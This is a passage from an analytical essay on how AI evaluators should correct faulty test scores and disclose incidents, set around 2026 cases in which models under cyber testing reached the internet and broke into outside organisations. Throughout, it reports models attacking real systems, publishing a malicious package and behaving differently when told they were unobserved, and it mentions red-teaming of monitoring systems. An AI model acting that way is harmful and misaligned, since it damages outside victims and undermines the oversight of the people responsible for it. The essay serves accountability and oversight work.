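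The effect of a rule can be hard to predict. In March 2026, METR tried changing its data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's recorded performance, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, so it crosses 50% sooner. An analyst who dropped a few faulty short tasks could see a similarly unexpected change, and would then be tempted to reconsider the rule.

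METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. It published these alternatives and kept its usual method for the headline figure. That was a sound choice, because readers can see how much the estimates depend on the method, and METR did not switch methods to get a particular result.

The evaluator should publish the original score beside the corrected one, with the date, the reason and the number of runs excluded. Somebody who based a decision on the 54% score needs to see that it is now 60%. Older documents will still cite 54%, and their readers need to know where it came from. Over several years, readers can also compare the pairs of scores to see whether an evaluator's corrections mostly favour the developers who pay it. When OpenAI changed its EVMbench scores without noting the change, outsiders could only guess what it had removed.

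### What METR and Epoch AI did with their old figures

Two corrections from 2026 show how much the remedy depends on where the fault lies. Neither involved a private security test, but both organisations published enough detail to compare them.

METR's mistake was in the analysis, where a penalty on steep curves flattened the fitted curves. On 3 March, METR raised a constant from 10 to 100,000 to give the data more weight against the penalty, which no longer has any practical effect. The runs were sound, so METR could recalculate every model's horizon without repeating them.

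The correction lowered recent models' horizons at a 50% success rate by up to 20%, but generally raised their horizons at an 80% success rate, which the same mistake had made too low. A notice that mentioned only the decrease would have misled anyone who used the 80% figures.

METR replaced the old values on its tracker. In the tracker's log, METR wrote only that it had corrected "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without giving the size or direction of the change. It gave both in a note on 20 March, with a chart of the original and corrected horizons for every model. The tracker still offers the 2025 series, but that series uses a smaller set of tasks, so readers who want the figures that METR replaced in March have to find the note.

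FrontierMath's faults were in the tasks, and there were many more of them than Epoch AI had expected. At the original release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong. In January 2026 it corrected two problems in the hardest tier. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. The other had a faulty question, so Epoch reran that problem for every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. It did not rerun the problem for the other models, so their scores could be too low by at most about two percentage points each.

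Epoch AI then used AI to search for errors in a larger review. On 11 May, before it had finished checking the flagged errors, Epoch warned readers in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably right. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

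Epoch kept the old version online under the label "v1, old" and linked to it from the new one, so anyone can still look up an old score and see which problem set it belongs to. The new version required new runs. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, reports that Epoch first added new scores for a selection of notable models. Scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar. One model's old score can't be compared fairly with another's new score, because the old score is probably too low.

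METR's correction made models easier to compare, because every model got a new figure on the same day, while Epoch's made old numbers easier to trace. An evaluator that corrects a security test could do both by keeping the old scores on a labelled page and marking any model that it has not yet retested. Epoch's warning in May is also worth copying, because readers knew not to rely on small differences between the old scores during the month when they did not yet know which problems were wrong or what the new scores would be.

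## Telling clients, affected parties and the public

A corrected page reaches only the people who visit it, so an evaluator who finds a fault also has to contact people who may not know about it.

Other clients whose runs used the faulty component need a list of those runs, which they can't compile themselves because the component belongs to the evaluator. Outsiders whose systems a model entered need to know when and how it got in and what it took or changed, so they can replace stolen passwords and undo the damage. They don't need the test score. Authorities need enough information to judge whether anyone else is in danger, for example because a malicious package is still running on other computers. Readers who relied on the published result need to know which conclusion has changed, but have little need for the victim's name.

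The public disclosures of 2026 dealt almost entirely with the break-ins, so they gave this last group very little.

### How the 2026 disclosures compare

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, but has still to reach one of them |
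| 28 July | AISI detects its own incident and briefs the National Cyber Security Centre |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that OpenAI's models were involved |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in its incident |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes an account of both incidents and links to AISI's report |
| Early August | Meta confirms its incident |
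| August | Irregular publishes its findings |
| September | Google confirms its incidents from May, after a newspaper report; Anthropic discloses a fourth incident, from January |
| 3 November | Irregular's chief executive blames human error and time pressure |

The first companies to publish did so soon after they learned of the incidents. Anthropic told the public six days after identifying its break-ins, and OpenAI six days after hearing from Irregular. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 harmful actions by AI agents, kept by the security company Manifold, in which the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Anthropic took longer than that median, since the earliest of its first three incidents dated from April, at least 91 days before it published. Anthropic was unaware of that incident for nearly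 all of that time, so better monitoring would have helped the victim much more than a deadline for disclosure.

The order in which people are told also matters. Anthropic stopped its own tests on Thursday 23 July and told Irregular the following Monday. During those four days, Irregular could have kept running other developers' models over the same open connection. None of the companies has said whether it did. If Anthropic had called on the Thursday to say only that a model might have reached the internet from Irregular's machines, Irregular could have checked at once. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the first day it removed a more immediate danger by cutting off all access to the models under test, according to Pinsent Masons.

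The disclosures varied more in content than in speed. The detail ratings in this table are judgments based on the published statements and press reports.

| Who | Technical detail | Responsibility | Affected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | High: named two of the three models, counted the runs and described each attack | Shared it with Irregular, but promised to approach the fixes as if it were Anthropic's alone | Not stated |
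| AISI | High: named the models, counted runs and actions, and published a technical report | Accepted it for the open internet access and the lack of live monitoring | Reported a faulty prompt in some runs, but no change in scores |
| OpenAI, on Irregular | Moderate: described the attack, but gave no model name or run count | Cited a misconfiguration in the testing environment and promised to review its own approach | Not stated |
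| Meta | Low | Blamed Irregular | Not stated |
| Google | Low | Argued that it had not needed to disclose the incidents | Not stated |
| Irregular | Low: gave no dates or total number of incidents | Cited "human oversight" in the choice of name | Disabled the evaluation, but gave no scores |

Vague disclosures can lead to mistakes in the press. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's post of 4 August does not name the model involved at Irregular and mentions GPT-5.6 Sol only in its account of AISI's tests. The story also reports that Mythos confused the fictional company with the real one, an error Anthropic had attributed to Opus 4.7. Anthropic's account was available, but the reporter worked from Irregular's unsigned post.

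A true statement can also mislead readers if it answers a different audience's question. Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Its customers were the AI developers, not the companies that the models had attacked. Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised Irregular's explanation of the shared name, told The Record that the sentence was probably true as intended but could mislead because of where it appeared in the post. He also objected that the post named nobody responsible for the corrective measures and gave outsiders no way to verify them.

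In Irregular's defense, it told its clients more than it told the public. OpenAI reported that Irregular had informed it about related incidents at other developers. Calcalist reports that Irregular had notified affected parties and was working on better ways to share forensic evidence. These disclosures would have helped clients and victims, but not people who had read an Irregular score in a system card.

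Leaving out details, as Irregular did, is common. In Manifold's ledger, 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security products and set its own standard for full disclosure, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### Early notice or complete notice

For outsiders, an early notice is usually clearly better, even though it is likely to be incomplete and may be wrong, because a late one leaves them exposed to harm they could have prevented. A company loses some hours checking its logs after a false alarm, but if a correct warning comes a month late, a stolen password may have worked for an extra month.

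An early notice should describe what happened and what the recipient should do, and leave explanations of the model's behavior for later. The description of the break-ins in Anthropic's July post has proved largely accurate, although Anthropic later reported another incident and more damage. In September, however, Anthropic retracted the post's explanation of why the models had acted that way. AISI was more cautious, writing in its first report that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

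*Communicating Under Pressure*, joint guidance for companies that run technology services, similarly recommends sharing "what is known, unknown, and under investigation" and updating this often (quoted in ClearanceJobs). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) proposes two steps for legally required reports when rapid reporting would interfere with stopping the harm. The company would first send a simple notice that an incident had occurred, then a thorough report after resolving it.

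A better reason to delay public notice is that publishing the route into a company before the company has closed it could help other attackers. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had interacted with. Anthropic initially withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

This reason doesn't apply to most scoring errors. A warning that five tasks may be broken gives an attacker nothing useful, so the evaluator can publish it as soon as the suspicion is credible, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath in May. The main risk is that readers will ignore warnings if many prove unfounded. The evaluator should therefore state how strong the evidence is and when it will publish the next update. Without a date, the evaluator may never publish a follow-up. Meta promised a retrospective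 that does not appear to have followed, and Irregular announced a white paper without giving a publication date.

### A correction notice for the 50-task test

A correction notice should let anyone who used the old result decide what to do without rereading the report. In the invented example of 50 tasks, five were impossible and the developer had set a 60% threshold for extra safeguards. On the day it discovered the problem, the evaluator could tell the developer: "Five tasks were impossible. Model A's score on a working suite is between 54% and 64%. Do not treat it as below the threshold." After repairing and rerunning the tasks, it could publish the following notice.

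| Item | Correction to the April report on Models A and B |
|---|---|
| Fault | Five of the 50 tasks were impossible, because their shared machine image contained a patched version of the target software. |
| Dates | The evaluator used this image from 2 March to 6 May. |
| Affected runs | Five of Model A's 50 runs and five of Model B's 50 runs. An attached list gives their identifiers. |
| Scores | Model A: originally 27 of 50 (54%), now 30 of 50 (60%). Model B: originally 18 of 50 (36%), now 20 of 50 (40%). |
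| Conclusions changed | Model A reaches the 60% threshold. The evaluator also withdraws its claim that Model A cannot evade detection, because the model solved three of the five repaired tasks, which test this skill. |
| Conclusions unchanged | Model A scores higher than Model B. |
| Missing evidence | The developer has retired the tested version of Model B. The evaluator reran the five tasks on the released version, which may differ. |
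| Remedy | The evaluator has replaced the image and now runs a reference solution on every task whenever an image changes. |
| Original report | It remains online, with a link to this notice beside each changed score. |

The row on missing evidence matters because Model B's new score combines results from two versions. A reader who saw only "40%" would think it was as reliable as Model A's 60%.

The remedy can also change what a test measures. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. If an earlier test allowed access on purpose, the notice should state that later models will take a harder version, so a lower score won't necessarily mean they are less capable.

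The evaluator can't edit the developer's system card, so the developer has to put a link there too, and check whether later cards used the old score as a baseline. Anthropic's July post has a useful example of a visible correction, a dated line at the end saying that Anthropic corrected the name of an evaluation on 3 August. An evaluator should add such a line even for minor changes, because readers can't tell whether a silent edit was minor.

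In July 2026, American and allied cyber agencies advised software vendors to avoid silent fixes and blanket non-disclosure agreements, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). The guidance concerns security flaws in software, but silently correcting an evaluation has a similar drawback, because people who still use the old version don't learn that they need to act.

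### What a contract should require

Clients often learn about an incident only if their contract entitles them to. According to SC Media, most notification clauses cover a single engagement, so the evaluator has to report only if something went wrong with that client's own data, passwords or tests. Under such a clause, an evaluator that found an open connection while testing one developer's model might not have to tell its other clients, even if their models had used the same machines.

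The SC Media column proposes that evaluators should have to notify every client whose runs passed through a component with a material defect, no matter whose test exposed it. The notice would identify the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, and any outside network activity. It would also list the evidence the evaluator had examined and the evidence still missing. Clients would not hear about every bug, because the duty would cover only material defects in components their runs had used.

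The proposal is sensible but needs two changes. First, its examples are mostly containment faults, so a contract should also cover defects in the tasks, answer keys, graders and statistical analysis, which can affect scores. Second, the evaluator should not have to decide alone whether a defect is material, because it may not know the client's threshold or that the client is relying on five specific tasks to rule out a dangerous skill. The contract should instead require the evaluator to report any defect that could have changed a score, exposed an outsider to harm or broken the agreed test conditions. The client can then judge whether the defect affects a decision.

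A clause could read: "If the evaluator has reason to suspect such a defect in any component used for the client's runs, it will tell the client within one business day, list the affected runs within ten, and correct any published result." These deadlines are examples. If a complicated investigation needs more than ten days, the evaluator should send a partial list and explain the delay.

Developers may discover a fault first, as Anthropic did, so the contract should also require them to tell the evaluator at once. They should also agree to correct their system cards.

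Participants at a NIST workshop of more than 400 people in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. National Law Review advises companies to check their contracts with model developers for terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (who pays for the harm).

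Evaluators can usually warn other clients about an error without breaching confidentiality, which is the most common objection to wider notice. An evaluator may have promised not to reveal that a developer has an unreleased model, let alone that the model broke into a company, but other clients rarely need to know this. The evaluator can explain the error without naming another client or describing its model: "Harness version 14 had an open internet connection from 2 to 9 March, and 212 of your runs used it."

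If an evaluator has only a few clients, those it notifies may still guess whose test exposed the fault. This could harm the first client, but the harm is small compared with leaving the others to rely on wrong scores or to have more models tested with the same fault. Contracts should therefore allow the evaluator to share facts about its own equipment, while details of a client's model, transcripts and unreleased products can stay confidential.

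### Practices 8 to 10 of the American guidance

The last three of the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 concern reporting. National Law Review sets them out as follows:

- Practice 8, coordinating with affected parties, asks organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target. They should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own security staff, and pass on lessons to model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers.
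- Practice 9, notifying the government, asks them to meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police. After that, they can voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and its NSA counterpart about incidents and near-misses. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why.
- Practice 10 asks them to share information with the public. The Vanguard USA gives the timing as "as early as feasible", where disclosure is appropriate.

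Practice 8 would cover the security company whose scanner installed Mythos 5's package, since the model was not targeting that company. A transcript is especially useful to such a victim because it can show which passwords the model used and where it sent them, which the company might otherwise have to guess from its own logs.

Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga co-founder who criticised the monitoring practice, argues in TechRadar that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did consider victims in Practice 8, but it is voluntary, and National Law Review's summary lists no deadline for telling a victim and no duty to pay for the clean-up. The people at risk didn't agree to the test, so it is hard to justify leaving notification and payment to the goodwill of whoever ran it.

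Victims can be hard to reach, and Anthropic could not initially reach one of its three. CISA, which co-wrote the July guidance, was also hard to reach in May 2026, when a researcher found its passwords and keys in a public code repository. Nine of his emails went unanswered, and the agency learned of the problem when a reporter asked about it. Help Net Security reports that the guidance recommends a separate channel for security reports and an acknowledgement within two or three business days. An evaluator should set up such a channel for outsiders who notice an attack. If it can't reach a victim, it can ask the victim's hosting company or a national cyber agency to pass the message on.

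The guidance does little to ensure that readers of test results learn about errors in them. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's controls. An answer key that lists a nonexistent flaw involves no such action, so an evaluator could follow practices 8 to 10 in full without telling anyone that its scores were wrong.

National Law Review also notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. To keep that protection, the publication suggests that companies have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. Doing so may discourage companies from sharing timelines and transcripts with victims. They could reduce this conflict by sharing the factual record and keeping only the legal advice private.

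### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena explain that the three laws define these incidents identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm of at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

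They conclude that even OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face arguably did not have to be reported. The models may have used deception, and the test was not designed to provoke it, but an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries may not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. The incidents at Irregular fit the fourth category even less well. The models used a connection that was already open, and the published accounts don't describe them deceiving their developers to use it.

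Where the laws do apply, developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Arnold and Llerena say the report needs little more than the date and a short summary. They want lawmakers to require reports of serious events before harm occurs, and to give agencies the power to ask for details. Their criticism seems fair, since an agency can hardly judge whether a model's behaviour points to a catastrophic risk until somebody reports it. But their proposals also concern incidents, so they might not cover a wrong score.

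The reporting duties fall on developers, so an evaluator such as Irregular would not have to report anything under them. California's law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published a wrong score in good faith would probably be protected, but its defence would be weaker if it repeated the score after learning of the error.

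In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Most of the break-ins described so far would probably not qualify, though one that exposed personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights obligations. It is also debatable how far the reporting duty covers unreleased models.

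Data protection law may apply to the victim instead. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to report it to its regulator. A victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion can't do this until somebody tells it. The Record found in August that neither Irregular nor its clients had said publicly whether regulators knew about the break-ins.

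The EU rule closest to a duty to correct results is in the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to update their risk report to the AI Office if they have reason to think their case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A corrected score that takes a model past a danger threshold would seem to require such an update. But the update goes to the AI Office, and the evaluator's other clients may never see it.

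### Whether a flaw-reporting system would cover faulty tests

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a standard way for outsiders to report problems with AI systems. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Independent researchers who find a flaw often don't report it, or tell only one developer even though other systems have the same flaw. They may also fear legal action for breaking a product's terms of service.

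The proposal has three main parts. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, and any policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, they would also state how often the bad output appears. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and offer rewards for reports. A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and send them to every affected organisation.

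The proposal is about flaws in AI systems, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover an evaluator's open connection or a broken grader. It also classes evaluators under contract to a developer, which would include Irregular, as "second-party", and is mainly meant to help researchers who have no such contract.

Parts of the proposal would still work for faulty tests. Longpre and Appel want central coordination partly because one flaw often appears in several models. A fault in a shared harness or benchmark likewise affects many results. The standard report would need extra fields for the faulty version, the dates, the affected runs and any changed scores. The center could then publish the version and dates, and clients could check them against their own run records without revealing which tests they had bought.

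A central notice would be most useful for public benchmarks, because their developers don't know everybody who has run them, whereas a private evaluator can contact its clients directly. When OpenZeppelin disputed four of EVMbench's answers, it published its findings in a blog post, which many users of the benchmark may never have seen. They could have learned from a central notice that the answers were in dispute, and later whether anybody had confirmed the findings.

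Future NIST guidance may cover such notices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study what information organisations need to share about AI incidents. It is also considering adding a part to its incident guidance to cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A faulty test doesn't obviously fit that description, so NIST would have to include evaluation errors explicitly.

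## Who checks the evaluator

Clients and victims are notified of an error only if somebody finds it and is willing to admit it. The evaluator is often best placed to find the error because it built the test, but it may also lose the most by admitting it. No public case appears to show an evaluator hiding an error to please a client. The evidence is mostly about the conditions in which evaluators work, some of which favour honesty.

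### Why an evaluator may be slow

Commercial evaluators are paid by the developers whose models they test. Irregular is small and works for some of the largest developers, so losing one of them could hurt it badly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among an evaluator's requirements, meaning that the evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on that company financially or operationally. A small firm with a few big clients would struggle to meet that condition.

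A large firm can have a different conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator (one that works inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's) is Accenture, a consulting firm far too big to depend on Anthropic's fees. But the two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore has other business with Anthropic to protect. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

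METR comes closer to that ideal. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But developers give it model access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A displeased developer could withdraw them.

Secrecy can hide an error from the person most likely to recognise it. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes. This is a sensible way to protect a developer's secrets. But if a colleague on another project discovers that a shared tool cuts off long outputs, she can't check the unreleased model's transcripts for the same fault, and may not know whom to warn.

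Time pressure makes errors more likely and corrections more awkward. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An evaluator that finds a mistake two weeks later has to tell its client that the system card for a product already on sale is wrong. Apollo is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in criticising the old arrangement.

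Few people can repeat these evaluations. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described struggling to hire enough researchers, as Business Standard reported in *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A developer that doubts a result may find nobody free to redo the test before release.

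Errors also come to light when somebody acts on a result and it turns out to be wrong. For example, an engineer who builds a safeguard against a reported weakness will probably notice if the weakness doesn't exist. But this may not happen often, because developers may not act on many findings. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate public response from the company concerned, although developers may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it.

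### Why it may own up anyway

Reputation, however, gives an evaluator a reason to disclose its errors, especially if it depends on trust. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (passwords that give software access to a model) and later probed its public infrastructure. It also published the mistake in its time horizons along with the corrected figures. Neither admission did METR much harm, since the key gave access only to public models and the correction left its main findings standing. The two cases show a habit of disclosure, but not what METR would do about an error that embarrassed a developer.

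Repeat business can also favour honesty, because a client that discovers a concealed error has a good reason to leave. Clients seem more forgiving of an error the evaluator helps investigate. In its July report, Anthropic thanked Irregular for its close cooperation and said it looked forward to more joint work. The shortage of evaluators probably helped, since a firm that is hard to replace risks less by admitting errors. However, Anthropic, not Irregular, found the break-ins, so the episode doesn't show how a client would treat an evaluator that came forward first.

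Clients can also inspect the transcripts, which should discourage an evaluator from hoping that nobody will notice its errors, but this puts little pressure on the evaluator if the client rarely does it. Anthropic found its first three incidents soon after it started looking, but it had held some of the transcripts for months. It acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

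### METR's review of Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR that would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the models involved. By September the two had signed an agreement. Anthropic says METR has wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to interviews with employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR will also examine the January run with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had studied less closely than the other three incidents.

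METR was investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents by early October, according to Tom's Guide, but no findings appear to be public. On 5 November it published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the investigation. METR's list of updates up to that date doesn't mention the incidents, but it also omits METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack, so it is weak evidence that no report exists.

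The eventual report will be useful to outsiders only if METR can publish its findings, and METR's publication rights at Anthropic have varied by project. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company can block reports, readers of a published one can't know whether it blocked others.

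Anthropic gave METR better terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these in public without revealing the hidden information, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

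Redactions can matter even without a veto. In the November report, they kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates of how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Neither reason applies strongly to a misconfigured network, so a report on the incidents should need fewer redactions about the cause.

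### What transcripts can and cannot show

| Question | What the transcript shows | What else a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Its commands and the replies it received, if nobody altered the record | Network logs, to confirm them |
| Did the prompt match the agreed rules? | The prompt | The written description of the test |
| Was the target online? | Only whether the model got an answer | Logs from the target |
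| Was the internet connection open in a run that never used it? | Nothing | Network settings or a run record |
| Who left the connection open, and why? | Nothing | The history of changes, and interviews |
| Why did the model continue an attack? | The reasons it wrote down | Reruns with changed evidence |
| What would it have scored on a working test? | Seldom enough to tell | A full rerun |

If a model's attempt to connect to a database times out, the database may be offline, a firewall may be blocking the model, or the model may have used the wrong address. The transcript can look much the same in all three cases. If the logs show that the database was running and never received the request, a reviewer can rule out an outage and test the other two explanations by repeating the connection.

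Asking a model about its own actions is a poor way to check an evaluation. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 about its actions, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. A reviewer who asked only once might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says investigators in cases of this kind should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to find out what drove the misbehaviour and how training produced it. That access would help to explain why Mythos 5 published a malicious package, but not why Irregular's machines were online, which depends on what the engineers did and how the machines were set up.

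The access Anthropic lists for METR covers Anthropic's own transcripts and employees, but not Irregular's staff, network logs or change history. Without these, METR may describe the models' behaviour well but be unable to determine whether the open connection came from a misconfiguration, a misunderstanding or both. It might also be unable to count other developers' affected runs.

### What testing laboratories do

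Laboratories that test drinking water or measure the strength of steel have had to deal with faulty results for much longer. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for such laboratories, and accreditation bodies inspect them against it. Clause 7.10 of the 2017 edition covers nonconforming work, which departs from the laboratory's own procedures or from what it agreed with the customer. The laboratory must have a procedure that:

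- defines who is responsible for managing the problem;
- bases the response on risk levels that the laboratory has set, and includes halting or repeating work and withholding reports as necessary;
- assesses how significant the problem is, including its effect on previous results;
- decides whether the work is acceptable;
- notifies the customer and recalls the work where necessary;
- defines who can authorise the laboratory to resume.

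Under these rules, a laboratory doesn't have to stop work for every fault, and the phrase "where necessary" means it can judge whether the customer needs to know. The clause refers to recalling work. Changes to reports are covered by clause 7.8.8, under which a laboratory must clearly identify what it changed and, where appropriate, give the reason.

Suppose a water lab discovers that an incubator ran too hot from 2 to 9 March. The heat may have killed the bacteria the lab was trying to count, making contaminated water look clean. The lab has to find out which samples were in the incubator then, decide whether their results are still valid, and tell every town whose results are in doubt, even if only one has complained.

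Most of this transfers easily to AI testing. A shared harness corresponds to the incubator, and the duty to assess previous results would require the evaluator to check results for other clients as well as the one whose test exposed the fault. The standard also requires laboratories to monitor and record environmental conditions that affect their results, which might be temperature and humidity in a chemistry laboratory. In a security test, these conditions would include network access, so an evaluator that applied this rule would have a record of every machine's connection.

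Other laboratory rules are harder to apply to AI evaluations. Laboratories calibrate their instruments against reference standards, so a scale can be traced back to an agreed definition of the kilogram, but nobody has a reference model with a precisely known ability to break into computers. A water laboratory can keep part of a sample and test it again, but an evaluator can't retest a model if the developer has retired it, as may happen. Developers could solve this by keeping each tested version for as long as anyone relies on the evaluation's results.

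Laboratories also check one another by testing the same sample and comparing results. Two AI evaluators could do this only if the developer gave both the same unreleased model, and it would take more time before the release. But they wouldn't have to do it for every model. Even one shared test a year could reveal that an evaluator's scores were consistently too low, if the two used different harnesses.

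The biggest gap is that the standard's duty to notify covers customers but not outsiders. Unlike a water sample, an AI model might break into other companies' systems during testing, so an AI evaluator needs an extra rule for notifying those companies and another for notifying the public.

Accreditation would also need agreed rules for inspectors to apply. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found inconsistent standards, unclear terms and no standardised international rules for outside AI evaluations, according to Bug's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*. The institute's main concern was the security of giving outsiders access to models, but an inspector checking an evaluator's scoring would face similar gaps.

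Evaluators can invite an inspection before a full accreditation system exists. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and in October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. An outside team could attack an evaluator's test environments in the same way, and could plant a few impossible tasks to see whether the evaluator's checks caught them.

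### Standards, registries and laws

Current proposals mostly concern who may test a developer and what the tester may see. Few, if any, appear to require anyone to find or correct a faulty test.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. These conditions make errors easier to discover, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still test a model on a task that is impossible to complete. Independence alone also doesn't oblige the evaluator to correct the resulting score.

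The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which publishes information about them and accepts reports of misconduct. A client could check this registry before hiring an auditor. But an honest configuration error isn't obviously misconduct, so the registry might not show that an auditor had made many of them. It would be more informative if auditors also had to list their corrections, although the auditors that looked hardest for errors would then have the longest lists.

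The incident reports required by Illinois's SB 315 come from developers and concern dangerous events, so a wrong score alone wouldn't require one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill supported by a commentary in Fortune (2026), would have independent experts evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. In these evaluations, as in any audit a state requires of developers, an expert who trusts the underlying test results will repeat any errors in them. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the auditor to reexamine a sample of the tests, including the raw transcripts and network records.

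In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to bringing embedded evaluators into their companies. Later that month, leading developers signed a White House accord that promised independent external auditors. Both commitments are voluntary. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

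An embedded evaluator might still be the first to notice a fault in another organization's test. It could read the transcripts as they arrive from a firm such as Irregular, see that a model keeps failing to reach its target, and ask why. But the commitments don't require it to look, and the machines that caused the failure would belong to a different company.

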